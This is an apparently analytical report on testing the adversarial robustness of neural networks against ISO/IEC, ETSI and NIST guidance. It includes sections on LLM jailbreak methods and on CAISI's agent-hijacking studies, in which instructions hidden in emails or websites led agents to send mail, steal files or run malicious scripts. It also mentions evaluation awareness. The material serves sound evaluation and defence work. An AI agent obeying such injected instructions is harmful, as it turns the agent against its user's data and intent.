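Testers can use both methods, starting with the one that takes less work. Carlini and Wagner first ran a strong attack that took no account of the detector. If a defence fails at this stage, it will also fail against an attacker who knows about it, so the tester can stop. If it passes, the tester designs an attack specifically for that defence. The tester can add any adversarial examples this attack finds to the database, so that others can rerun them on the same model. A successful adaptive attack is therefore as repeatable as any other test, but the result of a failed one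 still depends on the designer's skill.

### Testing language models

Language models can fail in ways that a sign classifier cannot. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, for example by making it answer a request it should refuse. The attacker can usually write anything, so there is no norm or perturbation budget. There is also no single correct label, so a person or another model has to judge whether each answer counts as a failure. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Lower rates are better, unlike with accuracy under attack.

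Vassilev and colleagues describe three broad groups of direct attacks. The first uses gradients or another search method to find an effective prompt. In the second, people write prompts by hand, for example asking the model to play a role. In the third, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them and a judge scores the answers. The attacker model can improve its prompts without human help and needs only query access to the target. This qualifies the conclusion from 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A program can now adjust an attack to the target's answers, although that is less than working out how a defence works and where it is weak.

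Vassilev and colleagues list several public benchmarks and tools:

| Name | Purpose |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, AgentHarm, Do-Not-Answer | Measure how susceptible models are to jailbreaks |
| TrustLLM | Measures truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics |
| AgentDojo | Measures whether data from external tools can hijack an AI agent |
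| Garak, PyRIT | Help developers find vulnerabilities |

The NIST document does not rank these or give a score that a model should reach. A notice at the front says that naming a product does not mean NIST recommends it.

Vassilev and colleagues call current evaluations useful but warn that they may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit. They also suggest continuing to evaluate models after release, because results may change when someone invents a new attack or the developer improves the model's capabilities.

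They define red teaming as "a structured testing effort", often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities. Red teaming is broader than adaptive attack because a red team may also look for unforeseen harmful behaviour, and the definition does not require the team to know how the system's defences work. A developer's statement that a red team tested its model therefore does not show that anyone tried to defeat a particular defence.

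Vassilev and colleagues think adversarial testing before release is worthwhile because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack more trouble than many attackers will accept. For high-stakes systems, they advise organisations to consider other measures as well, such as assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting which data and tools the model can access.

### Hijacking an AI agent

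In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which compares fixed and adaptive tests on an AI agent. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection.

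CAISI used AgentDojo, an ETH Zurich framework that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo's tests.

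1. Staff ran the existing attacks. The strongest succeeded 11% of the time.
2. Together with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks.
3. They tried the new attacks on workspace tasks that they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time.
4. They ran the same attacks in the other three settings, where these also worked.

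The held-back tasks showed that the attacks did not depend on the tasks used to develop them. The fixed test correctly showed that the new version of the model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but it greatly underestimated what an attacker could achieve by studying the new version. The experiment covered one model, which newer ones have long since replaced, so the 81% does not describe current agents.

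CAISI also examined repeated attempts. Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so an attacker who fails once may succeed later. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be close to 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing while others succeeded easily. Testers who report a success rate should also report how many attempts were allowed.

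An average can also hide differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Downloading and running a malicious script was highly successful and very dangerous, since it could enable other attacks. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the average.

About a year later, NIST published CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people had made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. That is not surprising, given an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. A buyer can learn more from the differences between models. Some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

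CAISI reports that attacks developed on more robust models in the competition were especially likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with image classifiers. A database of stored attacks should therefore include attacks that worked on the most robust models available.

### What NIST leaves to the tester

Vassilev and colleagues ask for strong adaptive attacks but set no perturbation budget, number of steps or attempts, or pass mark. They also decline to set an acceptable level of risk, and "deliberately" leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use an AI system in light of possible attacks. Two companies could therefore both be following NIST's advice even if one accepts an agent that attackers hijack in 11% of attempts and the other rejects it. The limit has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract,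 a regulator or the company's own policy.

A test plan that cites NIST AI 100-2 for its evaluation advice should specify the 2025 edition. The January 2024 edition also does not set a risk tolerance, but it has no separate sections on evaluation, benchmarks, agent security or real-world evasion attacks.

NIST has continued to work on testing agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about their security. The notice (Federal Register, 2026) cites CAISI's research on hijacking. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the request covered ways to measure security as well as improve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, responded by recommending work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This is related to the problem ETSI raises about systems designed to recognise test examples, but an agent might learn to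 recognise a test without being designed to.

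## What an attack that finds nothing shows about robustness

When a strong attack fails on an input, the tester can conclude only that this search, with these settings, found nothing.

### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The argument has four premises:

1. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget.
2. One adversarial example within the budget is therefore enough to rule the input out.
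3. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes, so an adversarial example may exist even if the attack finds none.
4. A formal proof covers all permitted changes, so an input with a valid proof does count.

Every input that counts towards robust accuracy survives every attack, but an input that survives an attack may not count. Accuracy under attack can therefore equal robust accuracy or exceed it, but never fall below it. The fourth premise gives a lower bound, certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a proof that the model keeps the correct label throughout the budget. An input without a proof may still be robust. So:

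certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The second premise assumes that the budget is small enough that the true label stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses budgets from earlier research that are meant to ensure this.

They also explain that computing robust accuracy is NP-hard with the usual norm budgets, even for single-layer networks, so testers do not simply compute it. The ranking gives only upper bounds because certification often underestimates robustness considerably, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. How close an upper bound is to the true value depends on the attack and its settings.

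### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 pictures of road signs. The classifier gets 92% of them right without an attack, 70% under FGSM and 48% under a strong iterative attack. A verifier proves that the classifier is robust on 31% of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that FGSM succeeds only on pictures where the iterative attack also succeeds.

| Result | Pictures | Robust? |
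|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 80 | No |
| FGSM succeeds | 220 | No |
| Only the iterative attack succeeds | 220 | No |
| Both attacks fail, but there is no proof | 170 | Unknown |
| The verifier finds a proof | 310 | Yes |

Robust accuracy on these pictures lies between 31% and 48%. A better attack could show that some of the 170 unknown pictures are not robust, and a better verifier could show that others are. A tester who had stopped after FGSM would have reported 70%, which is at least 22 percentage points too high. Averaging the results of the two attacks would give 59%, although the iterative attack already shows that robust accuracy is at most 48%. Croce and colleagues cite averaging over attacks, instead of taking the worst case, as a criticism of an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC.

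The tester can also use the certified figure to judge how reliable the attacks were. Of the 920 pictures the classifier initially got right, at most 610 can have an adversarial example, because the other 310 are proven to have none. The iterative attack succeeded on 440, so it found at least 72% of the vulnerable pictures. FGSM found 220 of at least 440 vulnerable pictures, which is no more than half. Without any proofs, all 920 pictures might have been vulnerable, and the minimum share found would have been about 48% for the iterative attack and 24% for FGSM.

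A 95% confidence interval around the 48% is roughly ±3 points. As with any attack result, the interval covers only chance in the choice of pictures, not the strength of the attack, so adding pictures doesn't correct for a weak attack. With 100,000 pictures and only FGSM, the tester might report 70% ± 0.3 points, which is still too high by about 22 points or more.

### How the three documents treat an unsuccessful attack

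| Document | Weight it gives to an unsuccessful attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | None stated, only a general warning that testing has limits | Its public clauses do not discuss unsuccessful attacks |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | A pass, meaning that the test detected no vulnerability | How likely a stronger attack is to succeed |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Useful if the attack was strong and adaptive, but no guarantee | How much confidence a failed adaptive attack deserves |

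ISO/IEC call the robustness of neural networks an open area of research, with "limitations to both testing and validation approaches". That warning covers every method, so it does not imply that a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. But readers can infer that ranking from ISO/IEC's description of formal methods as proving a property over a whole domain.

ETSI appropriately defines a pass without claiming that the model has no vulnerability. But it also writes that robustness metrics allow "direct measurement" of whether a component is becoming more secure, which is too strong a claim for attack results. If accuracy under the same attack rises from 48% to 55% after retraining, the model may have improved, or the attack may be less suited to the new version. ETSI's proposed lower limit, the CLEVER score, is an estimate rather than a proof, so it could not replace the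 31% in the example.

Vassilev and colleagues come closest to the upper-bound argument. They ask for adaptive attacks and point out that many defences have no provable guarantee. For language models, they cite a more pessimistic theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. A failed search for a jailbreak then shows at most that such prompts are hard to find, which is still useful to know if the likely attackers have little time.

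### The case for trusting a strong attack

One objection is that the upper-bound argument is correct but ignores how reliable the attack is. If an attack usually finds an adversarial example when one exists, its failure is good evidence of robustness. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 pictures correctly and half of them have an adversarial example. An attack that finds 95% of these succeeds on 475 pictures and leaves 525, of which only 25, or about 5%, are vulnerable. An attack that finds half of them leaves 750, of which 250, or a third, are vulnerable, so surviving it is much weaker evidence of robustness.

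The objection therefore depends on how reliable the attack is on the model in question. Researchers can check this on the few models that have both an attack result and a proved lower bound on accuracy under attack. In 2020, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They ran it on a classifier of handwritten digits and measured 93.96% accuracy, against a proved lower bound of 93.32%. The RobustBench ranking lists a CIFAR-10 classifier with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proved lower bound of 32.24%. By the same calculation as in the example, AutoAttack found at least 87% of the vulnerable pictures for the digit model and at least 97% for the CIFAR-10 model.

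These results support the objection, but both models are unusual. Their developers trained them to be easy to verify, which can greatly reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 93.68% for the top model in the RobustBench ranking. RobustBench lists no proved figure for its leading models, so readers can't tell from the ranking how close their upper bounds are to the true values.

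### What happened when researchers retested published models

AutoAttack consists of two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, and the tester has no settings to choose. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers to check the published accuracy figures. Of 49 models without random components, 48 had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

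This history is a reason not to rely on whatever attack a developer chooses. It is weaker evidence against attack-based testing in general, because AutoAttack lowered the figure by no more than 10 points for 36 of the 49 models. But the developers could not tell from their own results whether their model was one of those 36.

A single strong attack can fail almost completely on a model that is not robust. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 93.52% on ordinary pictures and 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which would suggest almost perfect robustness. With the newer loss, the same algorithm reduced its accuracy to zero. Each of the four attacks in AutoAttack did much worse than the best of them on at least one model. The largest shortfalls were 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for Fast Adaptive Boundary and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with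 the newer loss. AutoAttack is strong largely because its attacks tend to fail on different models. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Where other attacks beat AutoAttack

RobustBench shows how well AutoAttack's own figures have held up. Its CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ changes of about 8 out of 255 brightness levels has 99 entries, the newest from 2024. Next to each AutoAttack result, it gives the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has reached. The two figures are the same for 83 entries and differ by less than half a point for another twelve. The other four differ by more:

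| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger version | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples made on the model it was based on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

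MeanSparse is an extra step that developers add to a network that is already trained. It seemed to raise the underlying model's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, enough for first place. An attack that took account of the extra step lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the model without MeanSparse. The smaller version and a third version, in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), also dropped below their underlying models. An error of two or three points therefore made a defence look helpful when it may have done nothing. Even the corrected comparison is not conclusive, because both figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

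AutoAttack has a warning for results that may be unreliable. According to Croce and colleagues, one sign of trouble is that the black-box Square Attack does better than the white-box attacks before it. The ranking shows the warning for the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All models but not for either version of MeanSparse, so a tester who relied on the warning would have missed the error at the top of the table.

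The good record on the other 95 entries has limits. A model's figure may have stood because few people tried to lower it. RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack is reliable on them. It would exclude the sign classifier that rounds its pixels, for instance. An assessor who has to test a finished product cannot exclude it for this reason. RobustBench's project page describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

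The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues best supports the objection. AutoAttack reduced a released version's accuracy to 44.04%, not far below the 45.8% that they reported. RobustBench still lists no lower figure, although researchers have long tried out new attacks on the model. When many different attacks give similar figures, it is reasonable to think the true robust accuracy is not far below them.

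So the objection is largely right about ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, for which the AutoAttack figure is probably within a percentage point of what the best known attacks would give. The figure is much less trustworthy for an unfamiliar defence, and a tester should attack such a defence adaptively before drawing any conclusion from a failed standard attack.

### Standard attacks in 2025 and 2026

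AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Weaker tests still give noticeably higher accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with one method had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack with the same budget. A tester who used only PGD would have overstated their robustness by at least 8.88 percentage points.

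Shortening AutoAttack does less harm. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version that uses 40 steps instead of 100 and omits the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. This version gave accuracies about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. That difference hardly matters for a rough estimate, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar accuracies.

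Agreement between different attacks is further evidence that AutoAttack's estimate is close to a model's true robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents BETA, an attack that avoids the kind of substitute loss PGD relies on. On CIFAR-10, BETA gave the same accuracies as AutoAttack without using restarts or adaptive step sizes. Such agreement is weaker evidence if a defence masks its gradients, since that could cause several gradient-based attacks to fail at once.

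AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All by 11 points, even though it included Square Attack, which does not use gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that including Square Attack makes AutoAttack results "unlikely to be inflated" by masked gradients. This is plausible for the adversarially trained models in that paper, but the k-Winners-Take-All result shows that it is not true in general.

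A milder attack can be good enough for comparing models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used a mix of FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without special training to below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to compare. Its conclusions about training methods and model designs were mostly the same with either test. However, surviving the milder attack is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

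An attack can also fail because of a mistake in its code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests how well language models can write attacks on published defences. Its defended models have an average accuracy of 85.8% under an "attack" that returns every picture unchanged, and someone who saw only that number might mistake it for robustness. A simple safeguard is to run the same code on a model that should fail. On RobustBench, for example, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.78% to zero. If a tester's attack barely lowers the accuracy of such a model, its failure on the defended model is not evidence of robustness.

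### Attackers who ignore the budget

Both bounds apply only to changes within the budget. In the example with 1,000 pictures, even the 310 with proofs could fail if someone put a sticker on the sign. Croce and colleagues consider robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient, and point to research on other changes, such as altered colours and shifted or distorted images. The phishing attackers who cropped and blurred their images did not keep to such limits.

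Testing at several budgets helps a little. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* tests at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 brightness levels, whereas many papers use only 8. The results show how quickly accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes. But all of these budgets limit how much each pixel's brightness can change, so none covers a sticker or a cropped image.

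A budget can also allow inputs that could not occur in practice. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, often produce such inputs when researchers apply them to network traffic. If an attack fools a traffic classifier by changing the number of packets to 12.4, its success does not show a real weakness, because no attacker could send that traffic. But if an attack fails even when it is allowed to use impossible inputs, that is somewhat stronger evidence of robustness than a failure under realistic limits, provided the search was equally thorough.

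### From the tested model to the product

ETSI's report covers only tests of the model, and the model inside a product may differ from the one the tester attacked. Developers often compress a network by quantising it, which means storing its numbers less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a quantised model keeps the original's weaknesses and gains new ones, because the loss of precision amplifies errors.

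Strictly speaking, neither the 48% nor the 31% in the example is a bound for a quantised version of the classifier. Its robust accuracy could be below 31%, since the proofs were about the original weights. The tester can rerun the successful adversarial examples on the quantised version, and each one that still works shows that this version is not robust on that picture. The remaining pictures need a new attack. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research in which attackers prepared a language model that seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful once quantised. A test of the full-precision model would have found nothing wrong, however strong the attack.

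Other parts of a product may protect the model, but developers can't assume that a second source of information will make up for a weak classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining several kinds of data, such as images and text, are not necessarily more robust when an attacker alters only one of them. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several kinds at once. A car that uses a camera and a laser scanner therefore needs tests that alter each input separately and both together.

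## From description to requirement in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 and ETSI EN 304 223

None of the three guidance documents requires manufacturers to test their products this way, but two newer texts from the same standards bodies contain the word "shall". ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the draft third part of the neural-network series, covers statistical methods. ETSI EN 304 223 is a finished standard on AI security. Those requirements bind only organisations that claim conformity, by choice or because a law or contract requires it.

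ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 and ETSI EN 304 223 mostly require documents and tests. An auditor can check these requirements by looking for the document, such as a description of the attack settings, or for a record of the test. A requirement that a model withstand attacks would be harder to check, because the auditor would need to know the model's robust accuracy, and attacks only give an upper bound on that.

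### Where the ISO draft stands

A Draft International Standard (DIS) is the version on which ISO's national members vote. ISO (2025) dated this draft 8 December 2025 and warned on the cover that it may change without notice. ISO lists the project as under development, at stage 40.60, "close of voting". The Serbian catalogue entry dates that stage to 28 April 2026, and ISO still listed it as a draft in June. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the requirements below could still change.

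### What the team has to settle before testing

The draft follows an AI system from inception to retirement. At inception, the team has to identify and evaluate risks to robustness, and to document its objectives and metrics. For any statistical assessment, ISO also requires the organisation to define and document:

- the intended domain of use, meaning the range of inputs the system is supposed to process;
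- whether the assessment concerns robustness inside or outside that domain, and which unusual circumstances or other domains it includes;
- how the system should respond to a changed input, if the chosen method needs this.

ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Testing it with background noise falls inside its domain, while testing it with Austrian German falls outside. ISO places adversarial robustness inside the domain, so the maker of a road-sign classifier cannot dismiss adversarial examples as inputs the product was never meant to handle.

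When describing perturbations, the organisation must document its criteria for unusual circumstances, but the draft only recommends ("should") a formal description of each type of challenge, its variability and its intensity. For an attack, the intensity would naturally be the perturbation budget ε with its norm, but the draft does not mention norms.

The team must set thresholds before the assessment and justify each one in writing. These requirements partly prevent what the workflow in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 allowed, which was for a team to relax its test after a failure. A team that sets no threshold at inception may still set one during development, after a baseline evaluation of performance. If that evaluation included a trial attack that lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points, the team could then set the maximum allowed drop at 30 points.

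During verification, the team tests each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations, such as an attack on a picture taken in fog. It also has to compare the results for each part of the domain with that part's threshold. If the team treats stop signs as a separate part, this comparison would reveal a classifier that misreads all 50 of them but is 95% accurate overall.

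If developers quantise a tested network for a particular device, the draft recommends but does not require a statistical check that the network still meets its thresholds. Any such check must consider the effect of the new arithmetic. Once the system is in use, the team must regularly collect representative data and test the system against the original thresholds. Ordinary use produces few adversarial examples, so this monitoring does not repeat an attack-based test.

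### Two procedures that end in a verdict

The performance-drop procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a metric that suits the task and fix the largest acceptable drop.
2. Measure performance under expected conditions.
3. Measure it in the same way under unexpected conditions.
4. Subtract. If the drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property".

ISO's examples of unexpected conditions include random noise and adversarial examples.

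The failure-rate procedure suits disturbances that the tester understands well enough to model. The tester applies the disturbance to many inputs and calculates the percentage that fail. The system again counts as robust if this failure rate is below a threshold fixed in advance. The examples come from CheckList, a method for testing language systems. A tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to a social media post, and check that the output stays the same. Such tests need no labels, because they compare the model's answers with each other.

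An attack-based test could use either procedure, and the draft is not consistent about which. It mentions adversarial testing under performance drops, where it describes the decision as a comparison between data inside and outside the domain, although it places adversarial robustness inside the domain. Its separate passage on adversarial robustness uses a misclassification rate, which is closer to a failure rate. For the 1,000 pictures of road signs, the choice leads to different figures:

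| Measure | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 22 points | 44 points |
| Share of all 1,000 pictures that the model misclassifies | 30% | 52% |
| Share of the 920 initially correct pictures that the attack flips | 24% | 48% |

With a limit of 25, the FGSM result passes under the first and third measures but fails under the second, so a threshold means little unless the team also states the formula.

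### Two sentences on adversarial robustness

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 explains how to measure adversarial robustness in two sentences at the end of its clause on datasets. The first proposes the misclassification rate of inputs under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", in effect a perturbation budget. The second gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as example methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network, and the draft does not explain how such a technique would produce an adversarial example. Its bibliography omits both the paper that introduced FGSM and the main paper on PGD.

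Both sentences use "can", which expresses a possibility in ISO's drafting conventions. An organisation could conform to the draft without running any attack, provided it could defend the omission in its risk assessment.

The passage leaves out most of what determines an attack's strength: the number and size of the steps, the restarts and the loss. These are large omissions, since Croce and Hein found that changing the loss alone can turn an attack that fails on almost every image into one that succeeds on all of them. The passage also treats FGSM and PGD as interchangeable and does not call for adaptive attacks.

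The draft also does not specify what the attacker knows. FGSM and PGD both need gradients, so an outside assessor with only a query interface could not run either directly, and the draft names no black-box method. A separate technical specification on red teaming, numbered 42119-7, may cover some of these gaps. ISO listed it as an early-stage project in June 2026.

### A maximum drop of 30 points

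Suppose the developer of the road-sign classifier sets a maximum accuracy drop of 30 percentage points before testing. Accuracy without an attack is 92%. FGSM lowers it to 70%, a drop of 22 points, so the classifier counts as robust under the draft's rule. The iterative attack lowers it to 48%, a drop of 44 points, so the classifier fails. The model, pictures, budget and threshold are the same in both tests.

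The verdict from FGSM is wrong. The iterative attack found adversarial examples for 440 of the 920 pictures that the classifier got right, so the drop from ordinary accuracy to robust accuracy is at least 44 points. The verifier's proofs for 310 pictures show that it is at most 61 points. An attack can only underestimate this drop, so a measured drop is conclusive only if it is above the threshold, but the draft's rule also treats one below the threshold as conclusive.

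The rule makes more sense for random noise. If a tester adds noise to 1,000 representative pictures and accuracy falls by 5 points, that drop is an estimate of the average loss under that kind of noise. The estimate may be a little too high or too low, whereas an error caused by a weak attack always favours the developer. Testing more pictures will make the estimate more precise.

The ISO draft recommends using some other measures only to compare models and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". One of these estimates the smallest harmful change from a local Lipschitz constant, much like the CLEVER score that ETSI suggests as a stop criterion. Another measures the curvature of the network's output. The draft gives no such warning about attack results, although accuracy under FGSM deserves at least as much caution.

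### What the draft says about soundness

The draft comes closest to the upper-bound argument in its clause on statistical reliability engineering. These methods sample possible changes to an input and estimate the probability that one of them makes the model fail. ISO contrasts them with formal methods, which can be sound, meaning that they never certify a property that does not hold. According to the draft, the statistical methods are not sound, but they can "explore the entire input space" and produce counterexamples. "Explore" can only mean that samples may come from anywhere in the space, since nobody could try every input.

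The same reasoning applies to attacks, but the draft does not repeat the warning in its passage on adversarial robustness.

Even in the clause on reliability engineering, the warning does not affect whether a system counts as robust. The team sets a critical probability, and the system counts as robust if its estimated probability of failure is lower. For the three-pixel classifier that rounds its inputs, about 1 random picture in 64 flips its label at ε = 0.1, a probability of 1.6%. With a critical probability of 5%, the classifier would pass, although an attacker who knows about the rounding can flip the label in a single step. The probability of failure is a sensible measure for dirt on a lens or noise in a sensor, but not for attacks, because attackers do not choose their changes at random.

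### Whether a duty to justify choices is enough

A defender of the draft could answer that a team cannot just pick FGSM and stop. ISO requires the team to document and justify how it obtained its test data, including "any tool, algorithm or other automated process" used to transform them. An attack transforms data, so the team has to name the algorithm and justify using it. An auditor who knows the research would not accept one step of FGSM as the only attack on a deep network, and a developer who expects such an auditor would run a stronger attack from the start. The threshold also has to reflect existing knowledge and good practice, which now includes a long record of weak attacks making models look more robust than they were.

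This defence is fair, but it depends heavily on the auditor. The draft offers FGSM as an example method, so a team can cite the draft to justify choosing it. The reference to existing knowledge concerns the choice of threshold, not the choice of attack. The team has to fix the threshold in advance, but no clause prohibits trying several attacks and reporting the mildest. Once the measured drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust", even if the auditor finds the justification weak.

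The duty to justify works better against a lax threshold than against a weak attack, because any reader can see that a permitted drop of 60 points is generous, but it takes some expertise to see that FGSM is a weak test. The draft would be safer if a drop above the threshold meant that the system had failed, but a drop below it meant only that a named attack, with stated steps, restarts, loss and knowledge of the defence, had not found enough adversarial examples to fail it.

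### Who has to test under EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) assigns duties to people and leaves the measurements to them. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, after publishing an earlier version that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. According to wired-gov, the standard builds on the British government's code of practice on AI cyber security and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

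Most of the duties fall on two groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators embed or deploy it in their own infrastructure, or maintain it there. A company that does both has both sets of duties. ETSI's main provisions on testing are:

| Who | When | What | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Before release | Test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment | shall |
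| System Operators | Before deployment | Test the system, with support from Developers | shall |
| Both | Before using a released model | Run its evaluations again | shall |
| Both | During security testing | Use independent testers with relevant skills | should |
| Developers | After testing | Share the findings with System Operators | should |
| Developers | During evaluation | Check that outputs do not reveal non-public parts of the model or training data, or give users unintended influence | should |
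| Developers | After a major update | Test again as if the model were new | should |

Suppose a supplier sells the road-sign classifier to a car maker. The supplier has to test it before the sale. The car maker has to run the evaluations again if it intends to use the model, and to test the whole system before deployment. A second tester is a safeguard because outside researchers have often broken defences that the inventors considered sound. But the car maker may just repeat the supplier's weak attack, and neither company has to hire an independent tester.

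ETSI is vaguer about what the tests should include. Developers and System Operators "shall analyse threats", and their threat modelling should cover AI-specific attacks. ETSI's examples are data poisoning and two privacy attacks: model inversion, which infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference, which works out whether a given record was in the training data. The list is open-ended but does not mention evasion attacks.

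They do fall under a broader duty, which requires Developers and System Operators to ensure, through design and implementation, that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. ETSI can hardly mean that systems must withstand every such attack, because it acknowledges in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Almost every image classifier would fail under that literal reading, since even the best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench misclassify about a quarter of images under attack. An auditor is more likely to ask whether the defences are reasonable for the threats the company has identified.

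The standard sets no perturbation budget, attack method or pass mark. Its testing provision requires that a model has "been tested", so a developer could satisfy it by running only FGSM, and a classifier with 48% accuracy under attack can satisfy it as easily as one with 90%.

### The examples in ETSI's guide

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered TR 104 128, adds some of the missing detail. ETSI wrote it in May 2025 for the earlier technical specification, whose testing provisions are almost the same. It is a technical report, so its suggestions are not requirements. It applies each provision to four example products:

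| Product | What the guide suggests testing |
|---|---|
| Chatbot application | Common weaknesses of applications based on language models, especially instructions hidden in PDF files that users upload |
| Fraud detector | Evasion attacks, in which someone designs transactions to get past the detector |
| Language-model platform | Jailbreaks, data extraction, memorised data and bias |
| Open-access language model from a small organisation | The same risks, with a light internal red team and volunteers from the open-source community |

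ETSI's most useful advice is to choose tests according to the threat model. It also recommends documenting each security control and linking it to specific test cases that check whether it works. This brings testing closer to an adaptive attack, because a test of a particular filter has to take that filter into account. For the fraud detector, the guide's example of a finding worth sharing with the operator is that the detector rejects fewer evasion attacks when the transaction involves a vendor the customer already uses, a weakness that a single accuracy figure would hide.

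The guide mentions open-source tools for running attacks, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. The choice of tool needs some care, since Cinà and colleagues found the Toolbox's version of Auto-PGD much weaker than the best version. The guide's examples for the testing provisions contain no budgets, numbers of queries or pass marks.

The guide lists ETSI TR 104 066, the catalogue of attacks, among the references for three of its testing provisions. The catalogue is therefore two steps away from any requirement, because the standard refers to the guide for examples and the guide refers to the catalogue. NIST's advice on adaptive attacks is even further from a requirement. ETSI lists NIST AI 100-2 as background for the principle on threats but not for the one on testing. It also cites the January 2024 edition, which has no separate section on evaluation, although the 2025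 edition had been out for nine months.

Auditors may eventually get more guidance from TS 104 216, a further document ETSI planned on how to assess conformance with the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to wired-gov. Without agreed criteria, two auditors could reasonably disagree about how much testing a "security assessment process" needs.

### A European Standard, but not a harmonised one

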